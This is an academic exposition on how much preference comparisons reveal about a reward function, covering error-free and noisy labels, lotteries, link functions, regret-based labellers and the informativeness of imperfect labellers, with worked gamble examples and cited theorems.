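Knox and colleagues use this example to prove that error-free comparisons of partial returns don't always identify the best policy (Theorem 3.2). An agent chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that wins $r_{\text{win}}$ or loses 10 with equal probability. Nothing happens after that, so each segment contains only one outcome.

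For any positive $r_{\text{win}}$, the labeller ranks winning above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above losing. There is nothing else to ask. The expected return of the gamble, however, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{win}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(-10) = \frac{r_{\text{win}} - 10}{2}$$

The gamble is worth 0.5 if winning is worth 11 and −0.5 if winning is worth 9, so the agent should gamble in the first case and play safe in the second. Both reward functions fit an infinite set of error-free labels perfectly, so the labels cannot determine which action is better. Errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model would distinguish the two reward functions, because the frequency of those errors depends on $r_{\text{win}}$.

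In this example, the wrong choice loses only 0.5 on average. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the framework of Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes-or-no answer. It classes a problem as prone to failure if a single reward function in the group disagrees with the rest, however small the possible loss. Lazzati and Metelli instead collect all the reward functions that fit the data into a "feasible set" and calculate the most a decision could lose if any one of them were true.

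In the gamble, suppose we know that losing is worth −10 and winning is worth between 0 and 20. Either action could then earn up to 5 less on average than the other. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them earns at most 2.5 less on average than the better action, and Lazzati and Metelli's rule would select this option. If we knew that winning was worth between 9 and 11, neither action could earn more than 0.5 less than the other on average, and we might not bother to collect more labels.

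### Segments that are too short

Skalse and colleagues attribute the failure of error-free comparisons to chance events in the environment, but they assume a labeller who can compare segments of every length. Knox and colleagues show with a second counterexample that if all segments have the same length, the failure also occurs in environments without chance events.

Suppose an agent has to leave a building. It can exit directly, for a reward of −10, or walk to the next room and leave from there, which takes two steps. All steps other than the direct exit have the same reward, either −4 or −6. If the labeller compares segments of one step, the labels are identical in both cases, because the direct exit is worse than any other step and the other steps tie with each other. But the route through the next room earns −8 in total if those steps earn −4, which is better than −10, and −12 if they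 earn −6, which is worse, so the best actions are again opposite.

Segments of two steps would solve this case, because the labeller could compare the whole detour with the direct exit. Knox and colleagues show how to recreate the problem for any fixed segment length by making the detour one step longer than the segments. If the detour takes three steps, rewards of −3 and −4 per ordinary step produce the same ranking of all two-step segments, yet the detour earns −9 under the first and −12 under the second.

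The clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments were far shorter than a game of Pong. Even a labeller who makes no errors may never compare the alternatives the agent has to choose between if they see only such clips.

### Sizes from trade-offs

When the labeller can compare sums of rewards, error-free answers can measure the rewards' relative sizes very precisely. Suppose a household robot earns a reward of $a$ for clearing a table and $b$ for washing a cup, with no discounting and no other rewards. The labeller prefers a segment with one cleared table to a segment with two washed cups, but prefers three washed cups to the table. Each label only ranks two segments, but together they confine the ratio $a/b$ to between 2 and 3.

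Comparing more copies narrows the interval. If the labeller also prefers two tables to five cups, $a$ is more than $2.5b$. In general, comparing $m$ tables with $n$ cups reveals whether $a/b$ is greater or less than $n/m$. Comparisons with ten tables on one side can narrow the ratio to a range of a tenth, for example between 2.7 and 2.8. This takes few labels, because each well-chosen question can halve the range. But the segments become long, since a labeller has to watch ten tables and 27 cups to answer one question.

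The same method could determine whether winning the gamble is worth 11 or 9 if the agent could play twice in one run. A segment with one win and one loss would have a return of 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, while playing safe twice would earn 0, so one error-free label comparing the two segments would be enough. In Knox and colleagues' environment, however, the run in effect ends after one outcome, so no segment can contain both a win and a loss.

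*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) generalizes this idea in a theorem showing that error-free choices between segments of all lengths can determine a person's preferences between uncertain prospects, even if the person never sees one. A long segment that alternates wins and losses has the same average reward per step as an even chance of each. Marklund and Van Roy call this temporal mixing, and it replaces the random mixing of a gamble. The theorem is consistent with the gamble example because it allows any sequence of states and actions, including ones the environment could never produce. It also assumes that later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones.

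Strong discounting does block trade-offs. Take one state and two actions again, but with a discount factor of 0.1. The worse action earns 1 and the better one earns either 1.2 or 5. If the better action earns 1.2, everything after the first step adds at most 0.13 to the return, so a segment that starts with the worse action cannot match one that starts with the better action. It also falls short if the better action earns 5. In both cases, the segment with the better action at the first point where the two differ has the higher return, and if one segment continues the other, the longer one does. The two reward functions therefore rank all segments the same way, although the gap between the actions is 0.2 in one and 4 in the other.

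All of this assumes that labellers add up the rewards in a segment. But the tenth clean cup may matter less to a labeller than the first, in which case comparing ten tables with 27 cups measures something different from comparing one table with three cups. Error-free labels can at least show that the assumption fails. If a labeller prefers one table to three cups but prefers six cups to two tables, adding fixed rewards for tables and cups cannot explain both answers.

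### Asking about lotteries

The other way to learn the relative sizes of utility differences from error-free answers is to ask people to compare lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose choices between lotteries obey a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility, and that the choices determine this utility except for its zero point and unit.

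The measurement works like the travel ticket between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Then offer the labeller the middle outcome for certain, or a ticket that brings the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The value of $p$ at which the labeller has no preference is the utility of the middle outcome. In the gamble example, the labeller is indifferent when

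$$p\,r_{\text{win}} + (1-p)(-10) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{10}{10 + r_{\text{win}}}$$

This gives 0.476 if winning is worth 11 and 0.526 if it is worth 9. One question about a ticket with an even chance of winning distinguishes these cases. Each error-free answer can halve the remaining range for $p$, so ten answers can narrow it to a range about 0.001 wide.

Skalse and colleagues apply this result to reward functions in their Theorem 3.12. If the labeller ranks all lotteries over complete trajectories, the data do not determine the reward function's scale, the rewards of steps the agent can never reach, or any potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state a number, called its potential, then adds to each step's reward the potential of the state it leads to (discounted by one step) and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose a trajectory has two steps worth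 2 and 3, without discounting, and the state between them gets a potential of 4 while the first and last states get 0. The steps are now worth 6 and −1, and the trajectory is still worth 5. Shaping redistributes reward within a trajectory without changing which policy is best.

The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect the best policy in the environment where the comparisons came from. Skalse and colleagues prove that, without lotteries, an error-free ranking of complete trajectories leaves open at least the same three things (Theorem 3.11), but they don't know exactly how much more it leaves open. In the gamble, the ranking leaves open every change that preserves the order.

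Nobody collects such data on a large scale, and doing so would be hard. Marklund and Van Roy point out that people can't take in a distribution over endless trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli's list of possible feedback includes a more manageable question, which is which of two policies is better on average. An experimenter could show a labeller ten runs of each policy and ask which agent they would rather have, though ten runs would give only a rough idea of how likely a rare accident is.

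The answers would also mean something slightly different from trade-offs. A person may think that two finished deliveries are exactly twice as good as one and still prefer one for certain to an even chance of two or none. No reward function that adds up within a run and averages over runs can fit both attitudes. Marklund and Van Roy avoid the conflict by assuming that such a reward function exists.

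Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions can fail too. One of them, completeness, requires that a person can always rank two options or call them equally good. But if one drive is faster and another is safer, the labeller may reasonably refuse to rank them. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. They record the refusal as a separate label and represent the labeller's values with several numbers instead of one.

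### When the order is enough

When each action has only one possible result, a labeller's ranking of complete runs from the same starting state is enough to find the best run. Any reward function that produces the same ranking will lead to that run.

Sun and colleagues argue that picking the best of several chatbot responses also requires only the order of their scores. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate this procedure, and its training objective doesn't change under any transformation of the scores that preserves their order.

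Order is also enough if people judge decisions rather than results. In the regret model, the labeller prefers the segment whose decisions are closer to optimal. If winning is worth 11, gambling is the right decision, so this labeller prefers a gamble to the safe action even when the gamble loses. If winning is worth 9, the labeller prefers the safe action even to a gamble that wins. The labels therefore show which action is best, and Knox and colleagues prove that, under this model, the error-free order identifies the best policies in general. But the model requires the labeller to already know which decisions are best. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

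The usual training of chatbots does need sizes, because it maximises reward while keeping the model close to its original version. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to $\pi_0$. If three responses were equally likely at first and $\lambda$ is 1, a model trained with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the order is the same but the shares are 49%, 44% and 7%. Developers can make up for an unknown reward scale by adjusting $\lambda$, since doubling it has the same effect as halving all the rewards, but this can't correct errors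 in the relative gaps between rewards.

How much better one response is than another also matters when a model must use one strategy for many different prompts, even if each response's result is certain. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a model that can't tell three queries apart and so must use the same strategy for all of them. The table, adapted from that example, gives the usefulness of strategies A, B and C, with two possible sets of values for C.

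| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, if it is nearly as good as A on queries 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| C, if it is clearly worse than A on queries 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

C comes second on every query in both cases, so the labels are the same, but the best strategy overall is C in one case and A in the other. Choosing a strategy for an unknown query is a gamble, and the rankings within each query don't determine the value of that gamble. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes the same kind of argument with two policies that differ on two prompts.

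According to Zhao and colleagues, standard training on such labels scores each strategy by the number of rivals it beats, summed over the queries. A scores 4, C scores 3 and B scores 2, so training selects A whether or not C is more useful. They also prove that no method using only error-free rankings can avoid this problem in general. For any such method and any original model, there are values for which the best achievable model is better than the method's result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often real tasks come close to that gap.

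Zhao and colleagues think that careful reasoning is one such task. A model that rechecks its work and goes back after a mistake may do well across many problems but look long-winded on any single one. For each of 50 questions, mostly from mathematics and logic, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that didn't. A language model acting as labeller preferred the direct answer in a large majority of pairs. Because both answers in each pair were correct, the test left out problems where backtracking would have corrected a wrong answer, which are the ones that would show how much it helps.

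## Theory: what noisy comparisons of segments add

If a labeller makes errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, an unlimited supply of their labels reveals everything that error-free labels would, because the majority answer on each pair is the error-free answer. The labels also reveal the exact rate at which the labeller chooses each segment in a pair. Skalse and colleagues prove two theorems about how much of the reward function these rates determine.

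### The reward of a single step

Their Theorem 3.8 assumes that the labeller compares all segments of any length that can occur in the environment, and that the rationality coefficient β is known. The choice rates then determine the reward of every step that can happen, including its zero point and unit. An error-free ranking of the same segments never determines the unit and sometimes determines only the order.

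The proof needs only one kind of question. The labeller compares a segment that contains one step with a segment that contains a single state and no step. The empty segment has a return of 0, and the other has a return equal to the reward $R$ of its step. If $p$ is the rate at which the labeller prefers the step, inverting the logistic curve gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta R}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

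With β = 1, a step that the labeller prefers to nothing 73% of the time has a reward of 1, and a step that they prefer 27% of the time has a reward of −1. With β = 0.5, the same rates imply rewards of 2 and −2. If β is unknown, a program can therefore find the zero point and the ratios between rewards, but not their scale.

This method doesn't depend on trade-offs between sums of rewards, so it also works where strong discounting makes those trade-offs impossible. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a worse action worth 1, we could not tell from error-free labels whether the better action was worth 1.2 or 5. With β = 1, a labeller who compares the two actions directly picks the better one 55% of the time if it is worth 1.2 and 98% of the time if it is worth 5.

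Noisy comparisons of segments still don't determine the rewards of steps that can't happen. This is harmless until someone moves the agent to an environment where those steps can happen.

Skalse and colleagues warn that the theorem relies very heavily on the precise form of the errors. If labels were flipped at random instead, even unlimited labels would reveal only the order of preference. The proof also requires labellers to answer unusual questions, such as whether one step of a robot's movement is better than nothing happening at all.

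### Whole trajectories

Theorem 3.9 covers a labeller who compares only complete trajectories from the agent's possible starting states. The choice rates then determine the reward function except for the rewards of steps the agent can never reach and potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. Neither ambiguity affects which policy is best in that environment.

To prove this, Skalse and colleagues pick one trajectory as a reference. The log-odds of choosing another trajectory over it, divided by β, equal the difference between their returns. Repeating this for every trajectory determines all the returns up to one shared constant, the reference's unknown return. The reward changes that shift all returns by the same constant are exactly those made by this kind of shaping.

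In the earlier trajectory, the steps were worth 2 and 3, and the middle state got a potential of 4. If the starting state also gets a potential of 1, the steps become worth 5 and −1, and the return falls from 5 to 4. Every other trajectory from the same start also loses 1, so no choice rate changes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) likewise concludes that, for sequences of states, the choice rates determine the returns up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy, though they may not determine the reward function.

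If β is unknown, the unit of the reward is also undetermined. Noisy comparisons then leave exactly the same ambiguity in the reward as an error-free ranking of lotteries over trajectories. In this sense, errors can replace lotteries, and the labeller doesn't have to be asked about probabilities. The equivalence holds because both theorems assume that the same return function governs errors and attitudes to risk. But a person's choice rates could follow one scale and their choices between lotteries another, a possibility that Baccelli and Mongin raised.

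Some training methods carry out the inversion directly. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes an algorithm that collects several answers about each pair of segments and uses the inverse of the logistic function to convert the share favouring one segment to a difference in return. The algorithm then uses these differences to adjust the policy without fitting a reward function.

### The gamble with errors

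Error rates also determine whether the agent should take the gamble in the earlier example, which error-free labels could not. The agent can keep a safe 0 or take an even chance of winning $r_{\text{win}}$ or losing 10, so it should gamble only if $r_{\text{win}}$ is more than 10. The labeller can compare winning with the safe outcome, which differ in reward by $r_{\text{win}}$, and the safe outcome with losing, which differ by 10. If the labeller errs less often on the first pair, $r_{\text{win}}$ must be the larger difference, and the agent should gamble.

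This test works for any link function that rises with the difference in reward, as long as the same function applies to both pairs, so it does not require the logistic curve or a known β. This is because winning and losing are equally likely, so the better action depends only on which of the two differences is larger.

The table gives the error rates for three labellers, one of whom has the 5% floor on errors that Christiano and colleagues assumed. The last row gives the approximate number of labels on winning versus safe that a program would need to tell a value of 11 from a value of 9 more than nine times in ten. This assumes that the program knows the labeller's choice model and that one of the two values is correct.

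| | β = 1 | β = 1, with a 5% floor | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on winning vs safe, if winning is worth 11 | 0.0017% | 5.0015% | 25.0% |
| Errors on winning vs safe, if winning is worth 9 | 0.0123% | 5.0111% | 28.9% |
| Errors on safe vs losing | 0.0045% | 5.0041% | 26.9% |
| Labels needed | 50,000 | 40 million | 1,000 |

At β = 1, the labeller makes about 1.7 errors per 100,000 labels if winning is worth 11 and about 12 if it is worth 9. In principle, this difference lets us tell the two values apart, but a data set with a few thousand labels would probably contain no errors on this pair in either case. The floor adds 5,000 errors per 100,000 labels regardless of the reward, which hides the difference almost completely.

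At β = 0.1, the labeller picks winning over the safe outcome 75% of the time in one case and 71% in the other. With 1,000 labels, chance moves the observed rate by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, so the two cases are usually distinguishable. If β is unknown, the program has to compare the error rates on the two pairs. These are only about 2 points apart, so it would need around 2,000 labels on each pair to tell the cases apart as reliably.

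### When the odds are uneven

If winning and losing are not equally likely, the program needs to know how many times larger one difference is than the other, and this depends on the shape of the link function. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the shape can determine which action is best. In their example, people prefer winning to the safe outcome 70% of the time, the safe outcome to losing 80% of the time, and winning to losing 90.3% of the time.

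The logistic link fits these rates if winning is worth 0.847, the safe outcome 0 and losing −1.386. A link that rises linearly up to a difference of 0.3, and then about half as steeply, fits them equally well if winning is worth 0.2, the safe outcome 0 and losing −0.3. Both links pass the consistency check with three options, so more labels on these outcomes would not distinguish between them.

Now suppose the risky action wins with a probability of 61%. (The printed proof has the odds of winning and losing the wrong way round.) Its expected return is

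$$0.61 \times 0.847 - 0.39 \times 1.386 \approx -0.024$$

with the logistic link, and

$$0.61 \times 0.2 - 0.39 \times 0.3 = 0.005$$

with the other. The agent should play safe in the first case and gamble in the second.

The two links imply different actions only if the chance of winning is between 60% and about 62%, and the wrong action is only slightly worse there. This range widens when choices are nearly certain. If people preferred winning to the safe outcome 73% of the time and the safe outcome to losing 99.9% of the time, the gamble would be better only if the chance of winning was above 87% under the logistic link, or above 83% under the normal link.

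Wang and colleagues show that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from comparisons if the link function is known. Their procedure keeps the set of reward functions that fit the labels so far. When the agent produces a new trajectory and these functions assign it roughly the same return, the procedure uses that value. Otherwise, the labeller compares the trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory many times, and the procedure inverts the link function, as in the proof of Theorem 3.9.

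The number of questions in their guarantee grows with the inverse square of the smallest slope of the link function. The logistic curve is almost flat at large differences, so raising the largest possible difference in return from 2 to 10 multiplies this bound by about five million. They suspect that a better analysis could reduce this dependence, but the underlying difficulty is the same as in the gamble at β = 1, where errors are too rare to measure.

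An algorithm can also learn without knowing the link function if the labeller compares policies. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) makes a small random change to the agent's policy and runs the old and new versions several times each. The labeller compares the two batches of runs by their average return. After many comparisons, the algorithm moves the policy in the direction of the change if the new version won most of them, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The link function only has to be smooth, increase with the difference in average return, and treat the two options symmetrically.

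The batches are essential because comparing single runs can lead a majority vote to favour the worse action. In the example with uneven odds, a labeller who compared one run of each action would prefer the gamble 50.5% of the time (0.61 × 70% plus 0.39 × 20%), so a majority vote would favour the gamble even if the logistic link is correct and the gamble is the worse action. With very large batches, luck averages out, and the labeller would prefer the gamble 49.4% of the time under the logistic link and 50.5% under the other link.

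Comparing large batches is close to comparing lotteries, so it supplies the missing information. But it also has the same problem as asking people about lotteries. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average the returns of a large batch accurately, and they recommend small batches, although these make it harder to tell similar policies apart.

### When care varies from pair to pair

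So far β has been the same for every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves how much depends on this assumption. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward times an attention multiplier, plus a default, which is a lean towards one option regardless of the rewards. The multiplier plays the role of β but can differ from pair to pair.

If both attention and defaults can vary freely, any set of rewards can fit any choice rates, because the default can make up whatever difference remains. The labels then don't reveal even the order of the options. If only attention can vary, any rewards that put the options in the observed order will fit, because the program can divide the log-odds on each pair by the proposed difference in reward and treat the result as the labeller's attention. Noisy labels then reveal only the order of the options, which error-free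 labels would also reveal.

A difference in care of only 22% can reverse the best action in the gamble. Suppose people prefer winning to the safe outcome 75% of the time and the safe outcome to losing 73% of the time. If β is 0.1 for both pairs, winning is worth 11. But if β is 0.122 for the first pair, perhaps because wins are more eye-catching and people look at them more closely, winning is worth 9.

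To resolve this, the program needs a restriction on how attention varies, or evidence about attention from a source other than the choices. More labels of the same kind or a larger network can't resolve it, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a Bayesian prior over rewards doesn't either.

### A constant added to every reward

Some ambiguities remain even if the errors follow the logistic model perfectly. For example, comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine the reward's zero point, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the choice rates.

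Knox and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. In their task, the agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal, so it should go straight there. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step and should avoid the goal for as long as possible. The labels on segments of equal length are identical in both cases.

This is consistent with Theorem 3.8, because the labeller in that theorem can compare segments of different lengths. At β = 1, a labeller comparing an empty segment with a single step prefers the empty segment 73% of the time if each step loses 1 point, and prefers the step 73% of the time if each step gains 1 point.

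The constant is harmless if every run has the same number of steps, since all policies then gain or lose the same amount. It is also harmless if runs never end and later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the return of every endless trajectory by 10, which is a case of potential shaping. But the constant can change which policy is best when the agent's actions affect when the run ends. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers often force all runs to the same length partly for this reason. In their own grid worlds, where runs ended at a goal or a failure, reward learning based on partial returns did catastrophically badly unless they corrected for the constant.

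Their remedy is to continue each run after its end with steps that always earn 0, which in effect lets the labeller compare segments with different numbers of ordinary steps. Suppose one segment reaches the goal in a single step and then has two of these empty steps, while another contains three ordinary steps. If each ordinary step loses a point, the returns are −1 and −3, and at β = 1 the labeller prefers the first segment 88% of the time. If each ordinary step gains a point, the returns are 1 and 3, and the labeller prefers the first segment 12% of the time.

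For chatbots, the labels leave a similar constant undetermined for every prompt, because labellers compare responses only with other responses to the same prompt. This doesn't affect which response to a given prompt scores highest, but a score of 3 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 1 on another from the labels alone. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the general point that learned scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

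According to *ResponseRank*, the exact condition for a fixed set of options is that the comparisons are strongly connected, meaning that a chain of recorded wins leads from every option to every other. Error-free labels can't satisfy this condition if there is a best option, because no chain of wins can end at an option that never loses.

### The discount rate

Errors can't reveal the discount rate either if all segments have only one step, because such segments contain no later reward to discount.

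Suppose an agent can take 3 points now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 4 points on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 3.6, so the agent should wait. With a factor of 0.5, waiting is worth only 2. A labeller who compares single steps, worth 3, 0 and 4 points, makes each choice at the same rate under both factors. If they compared the two-step segments at β = 1, they would choose to wait 65% of the time with a factor of 0.9 and 27% of the time with a factor of 0.5.

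Theorem 3.8 avoids this problem by assuming the discount factor is known, whereas Knox and colleagues treat it as unknown. The problem affects language models because developers usually treat each response as a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This choice matters in a conversation with several turns. A chatbot's clarifying question may score lower but allow a better response on the next turn, and comparisons of single responses don't determine how to weigh the lower score against the later improvement.

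### Judging decisions instead of sums

All these results assume that people compare segments by adding up the rewards in them. In the regret model, Knox and colleagues replace the reward of each step with the negative of its regret, which they define as

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ there and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal action has a regret of 0, and any other action has a positive regret. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps, and the choice model becomes

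$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_B-\text{regret}_A)}}$$

In a task with a reward of −1 per step, a segment that moves two steps towards the goal and one that moves two steps away both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people choose each one half the time. But each step away has a regret of 2, because it uses one step and adds another to the way back. The second segment therefore has a total regret of 4, while the first has none, and the regret model predicts that people choose the first 98% of the time.

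The two models can also rank the same pair of segments differently. Knox and colleagues describe a car that is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape reduces the second car's reward, while the first car has lost nothing so far, so the first segment has the higher partial return even though the second has the lower regret.

Their proof that regret-based labels identify the best policies (Theorem 3.1) covers both noisy and error-free labels. The only condition is that people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly between segments with equal regret. The theorem applies to segments of any fixed length, and the program doesn't need the discount rate as an input.

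The proof relies on the fact that regret can't be negative. The segments at the top of the labeller's ranking are therefore exactly those with a regret of 0, so every action in them is optimal. Since the comparisons cover all possible segments, this top group contains every optimal action in every state, and these actions define the best policies. The proof uses only the top of the ranking, so it doesn't depend on the link function or the size of any gap.

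Adding a constant to every reward is not a problem here, because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes their regret, and therefore the labels.

Judging by regret also makes it much easier to learn whether the gamble is the better action. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. At β = 1, the labeller prefers the gamble 62% of the time, whether it wins or loses. If winning is worth 9, they prefer the safe action 62% of the time. About 30 labels are enough to find the better action more than 90% of the time, compared with 50,000 for a labeller who judges outcomes. But the regret-based labeller is indifferent between winning and losing, because both follow from the same decision. Their error rates therefore measure how much expected value a bad decision loses, not how much better one outcome is than another.

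The saving depends on the labeller already knowing which decisions are best, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when people have less expertise. Assmus and colleagues object that people may not know the optimal policy, in which case they can't judge how far a segment falls short of it. In their model, people add up the rewards in a segment and then estimate how well the agent they are watching would do from there. A labeller who doesn't know the best route would therefore still prefer a segment in which the agent approaches the goal to one in which it moves away.

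Another measure still compares segments with optimal play but includes the effect of luck. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) calls it the change in expected return. It equals the rewards in the segment plus the best expected return from its last state, minus the best expected return from its first state. Without chance events, it equals negative regret. In the gamble, if winning is worth 11, it is 10.5 for winning, −0.5 for the safe action and −10.5 for losing. These values differ from one another by the same amounts as the partial returns, so the best action is just as hard to infer from the labels.

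Which of these models describes people best is a question for experiments.

### When a program mistakes regret for reward

Most programs assume that labels follow partial returns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if they follow the regret model instead. The program fits a number to each step so that the sums over segments explain the choices. For these labels, that number is the negative of the step's regret, known as the optimal advantage. In the task where each step loses 1 point, the program would learn 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, although the true reward for both is −1.

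If the program learns these values exactly, the mistake doesn't change the best policies. The highest value in every state is 0, so the best possible return from any state is also 0, and the agent achieves it by always choosing an action worth 0. These actions are also the optimal ones under the true rewards. The agent doesn't need to plan ahead, because the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best one. In simulations, agents learned faster from these values than from the true rewards.

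In practice, the values are approximate, and the constant that comparisons of equal-length segments do not determine becomes a problem again. Suppose the program adds 1.1 to every value, so that a step towards the goal earns 1.1 and a step away earns −0.9. The values fit the labels as well as before, but an agent that steps back and forth now earns 0.2 per round trip. Without discounting, it can collect unlimited reward by never reaching the goal.

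Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grid worlds with simulated labels from the regret model. They compared an agent that treated the learned values as rewards with one that took the action with the highest value in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, which agent did better depended, as they had predicted, on whether the agent could gain reward by going in a loop. If it could, the agent that treated the values as rewards avoided ending the episode, which helped in tasks where the best policy never ends and hurt in the others. If every loop lost reward, that agent tried to end the episode.

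Adding zero-reward steps after the end of each run moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues conclude that using the wrong model does less damage than expected, which could explain why methods based on partial returns work well even if people don't judge that way. They also warn that an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a run often remains.

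For a language model that gives a single response, the regret and reward models predict the same choice rates. The regret of a response is the best available reward minus its own reward, so two responses to the same prompt differ in regret by the same amount as they differ in reward. In longer conversations, the meaning of the learned score depends on how labellers judge responses, which the labels alone don't show. If labellers judge each response by how well it serves the rest of the conversation, as the regret model assumes, the score already includes the later turns, and picking the highest-scoring response is right whatever the discount rate. If they judge only the response in front of them, the score leaves those turns out.

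## Simulation: when a less accurate labeller is more informative

The theorems about noisy comparisons assume unlimited labels. When labels are limited, it matters how much a program learns from each one, and for some questions it learns more from a labeller who is sometimes wrong. Researchers can test this in simulations, where they set the labeller's rationality coefficient β and can compare the inferred reward with the true one.

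### What one label is worth

Suppose a program assigns equal probability to two values for winning the gamble, 11 and 9. The program is given β and one label comparing winning with the safe outcome. Neither a labeller who never errs nor one who picks at random can help it tell which value is right, because each behaves the same way in both cases. Labellers between these extremes err slightly more often if winning is worth 9.

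The usual measure of what a label teaches is mutual information, the average amount by which it reduces the program's uncertainty. Finding out for certain which of two equally likely values is correct is worth 1 bit. A formula in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives a close approximation for this case:

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta^2\,p(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the labeller picks winning if it is worth 10, halfway between the two values. Dividing $I$ by 0.693 converts it to bits. The factor β² grows as the labeller becomes more sensitive to the difference between 11 and 9, while $p(1-p)$ shrinks as errors become rare.

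| β | Error rate if winning is worth 10 | Information per label, in thousandths of a bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 47.5% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 1.4 |
| 0.24 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.0045% | 0.03 |
| Infinite | 0% | 0 |

The labels are most informative near β = 0.24, where the labeller errs about 8% of the time. This agrees with the earlier finding that the relative error in a measured difference is smallest when the choice rate is about 92%. Even at this β, the program needs about 400 labels to tell 11 from 9 more than 90% of the time, compared with 1,000 at β = 0.1 and 50,000 at β = 1.

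Errors don't help if the program only has to learn which option is better. If winning were worth either 10 or −10, one label from a perfect labeller would show which. At β = 0.01, a lower bound in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* implies that the program needs at least 250 labels to keep its chance of a wrong conclusion to 10%.

The amount of information also depends on the kind of error. With the 5% error floor that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the peak moves to about β = 0.2 and is roughly two fifths lower. With random flips alone, the information is zero at every error rate.

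### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) turns this effect into a rule for choosing among labellers whose different values of β are known in advance. The reward is a weighted sum of an item's features, and uncertainty about the weights $w$ is represented by a probability distribution $P(w)$. After each answer $I$, the program updates this distribution by Bayes' theorem.

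They score a belief in two ways. One score is the mean squared distance from the true weights, and the other is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the belief gives to the true weights. The program knows neither the true weights nor the next answer, so it averages the score $M$ over both:

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \int P(w) \sum_{I} P(I \mid w, \beta)\; M\big(P(w \mid I),\, w\big)\, dw$$

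The program calculates this average for every labeller and asks the one with the lowest result. For squared error, the average is twice the variance that the program expects to remain after the answer. For log loss, it is the expected remaining entropy, so minimising it means choosing the label with the most mutual information. Barnett and colleagues reject the common rule of eliminating as many candidate rewards as possible, because a higher β always eliminates more, even when the resulting belief is no more accurate.

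To find out when a lower β is better, they considered bell-shaped beliefs about a single difference in reward. The most rational labeller is the most informative if the belief is centred on zero, so that neither option is more likely to be better, or if the belief is very wide. A less rational labeller is more informative when the belief is narrow and lies to one side of zero, so that there is already little doubt about which option is better and roughly by how much. For such a belief, the formula for the gamble gives a best β of about 2.4 divided by the expected difference.

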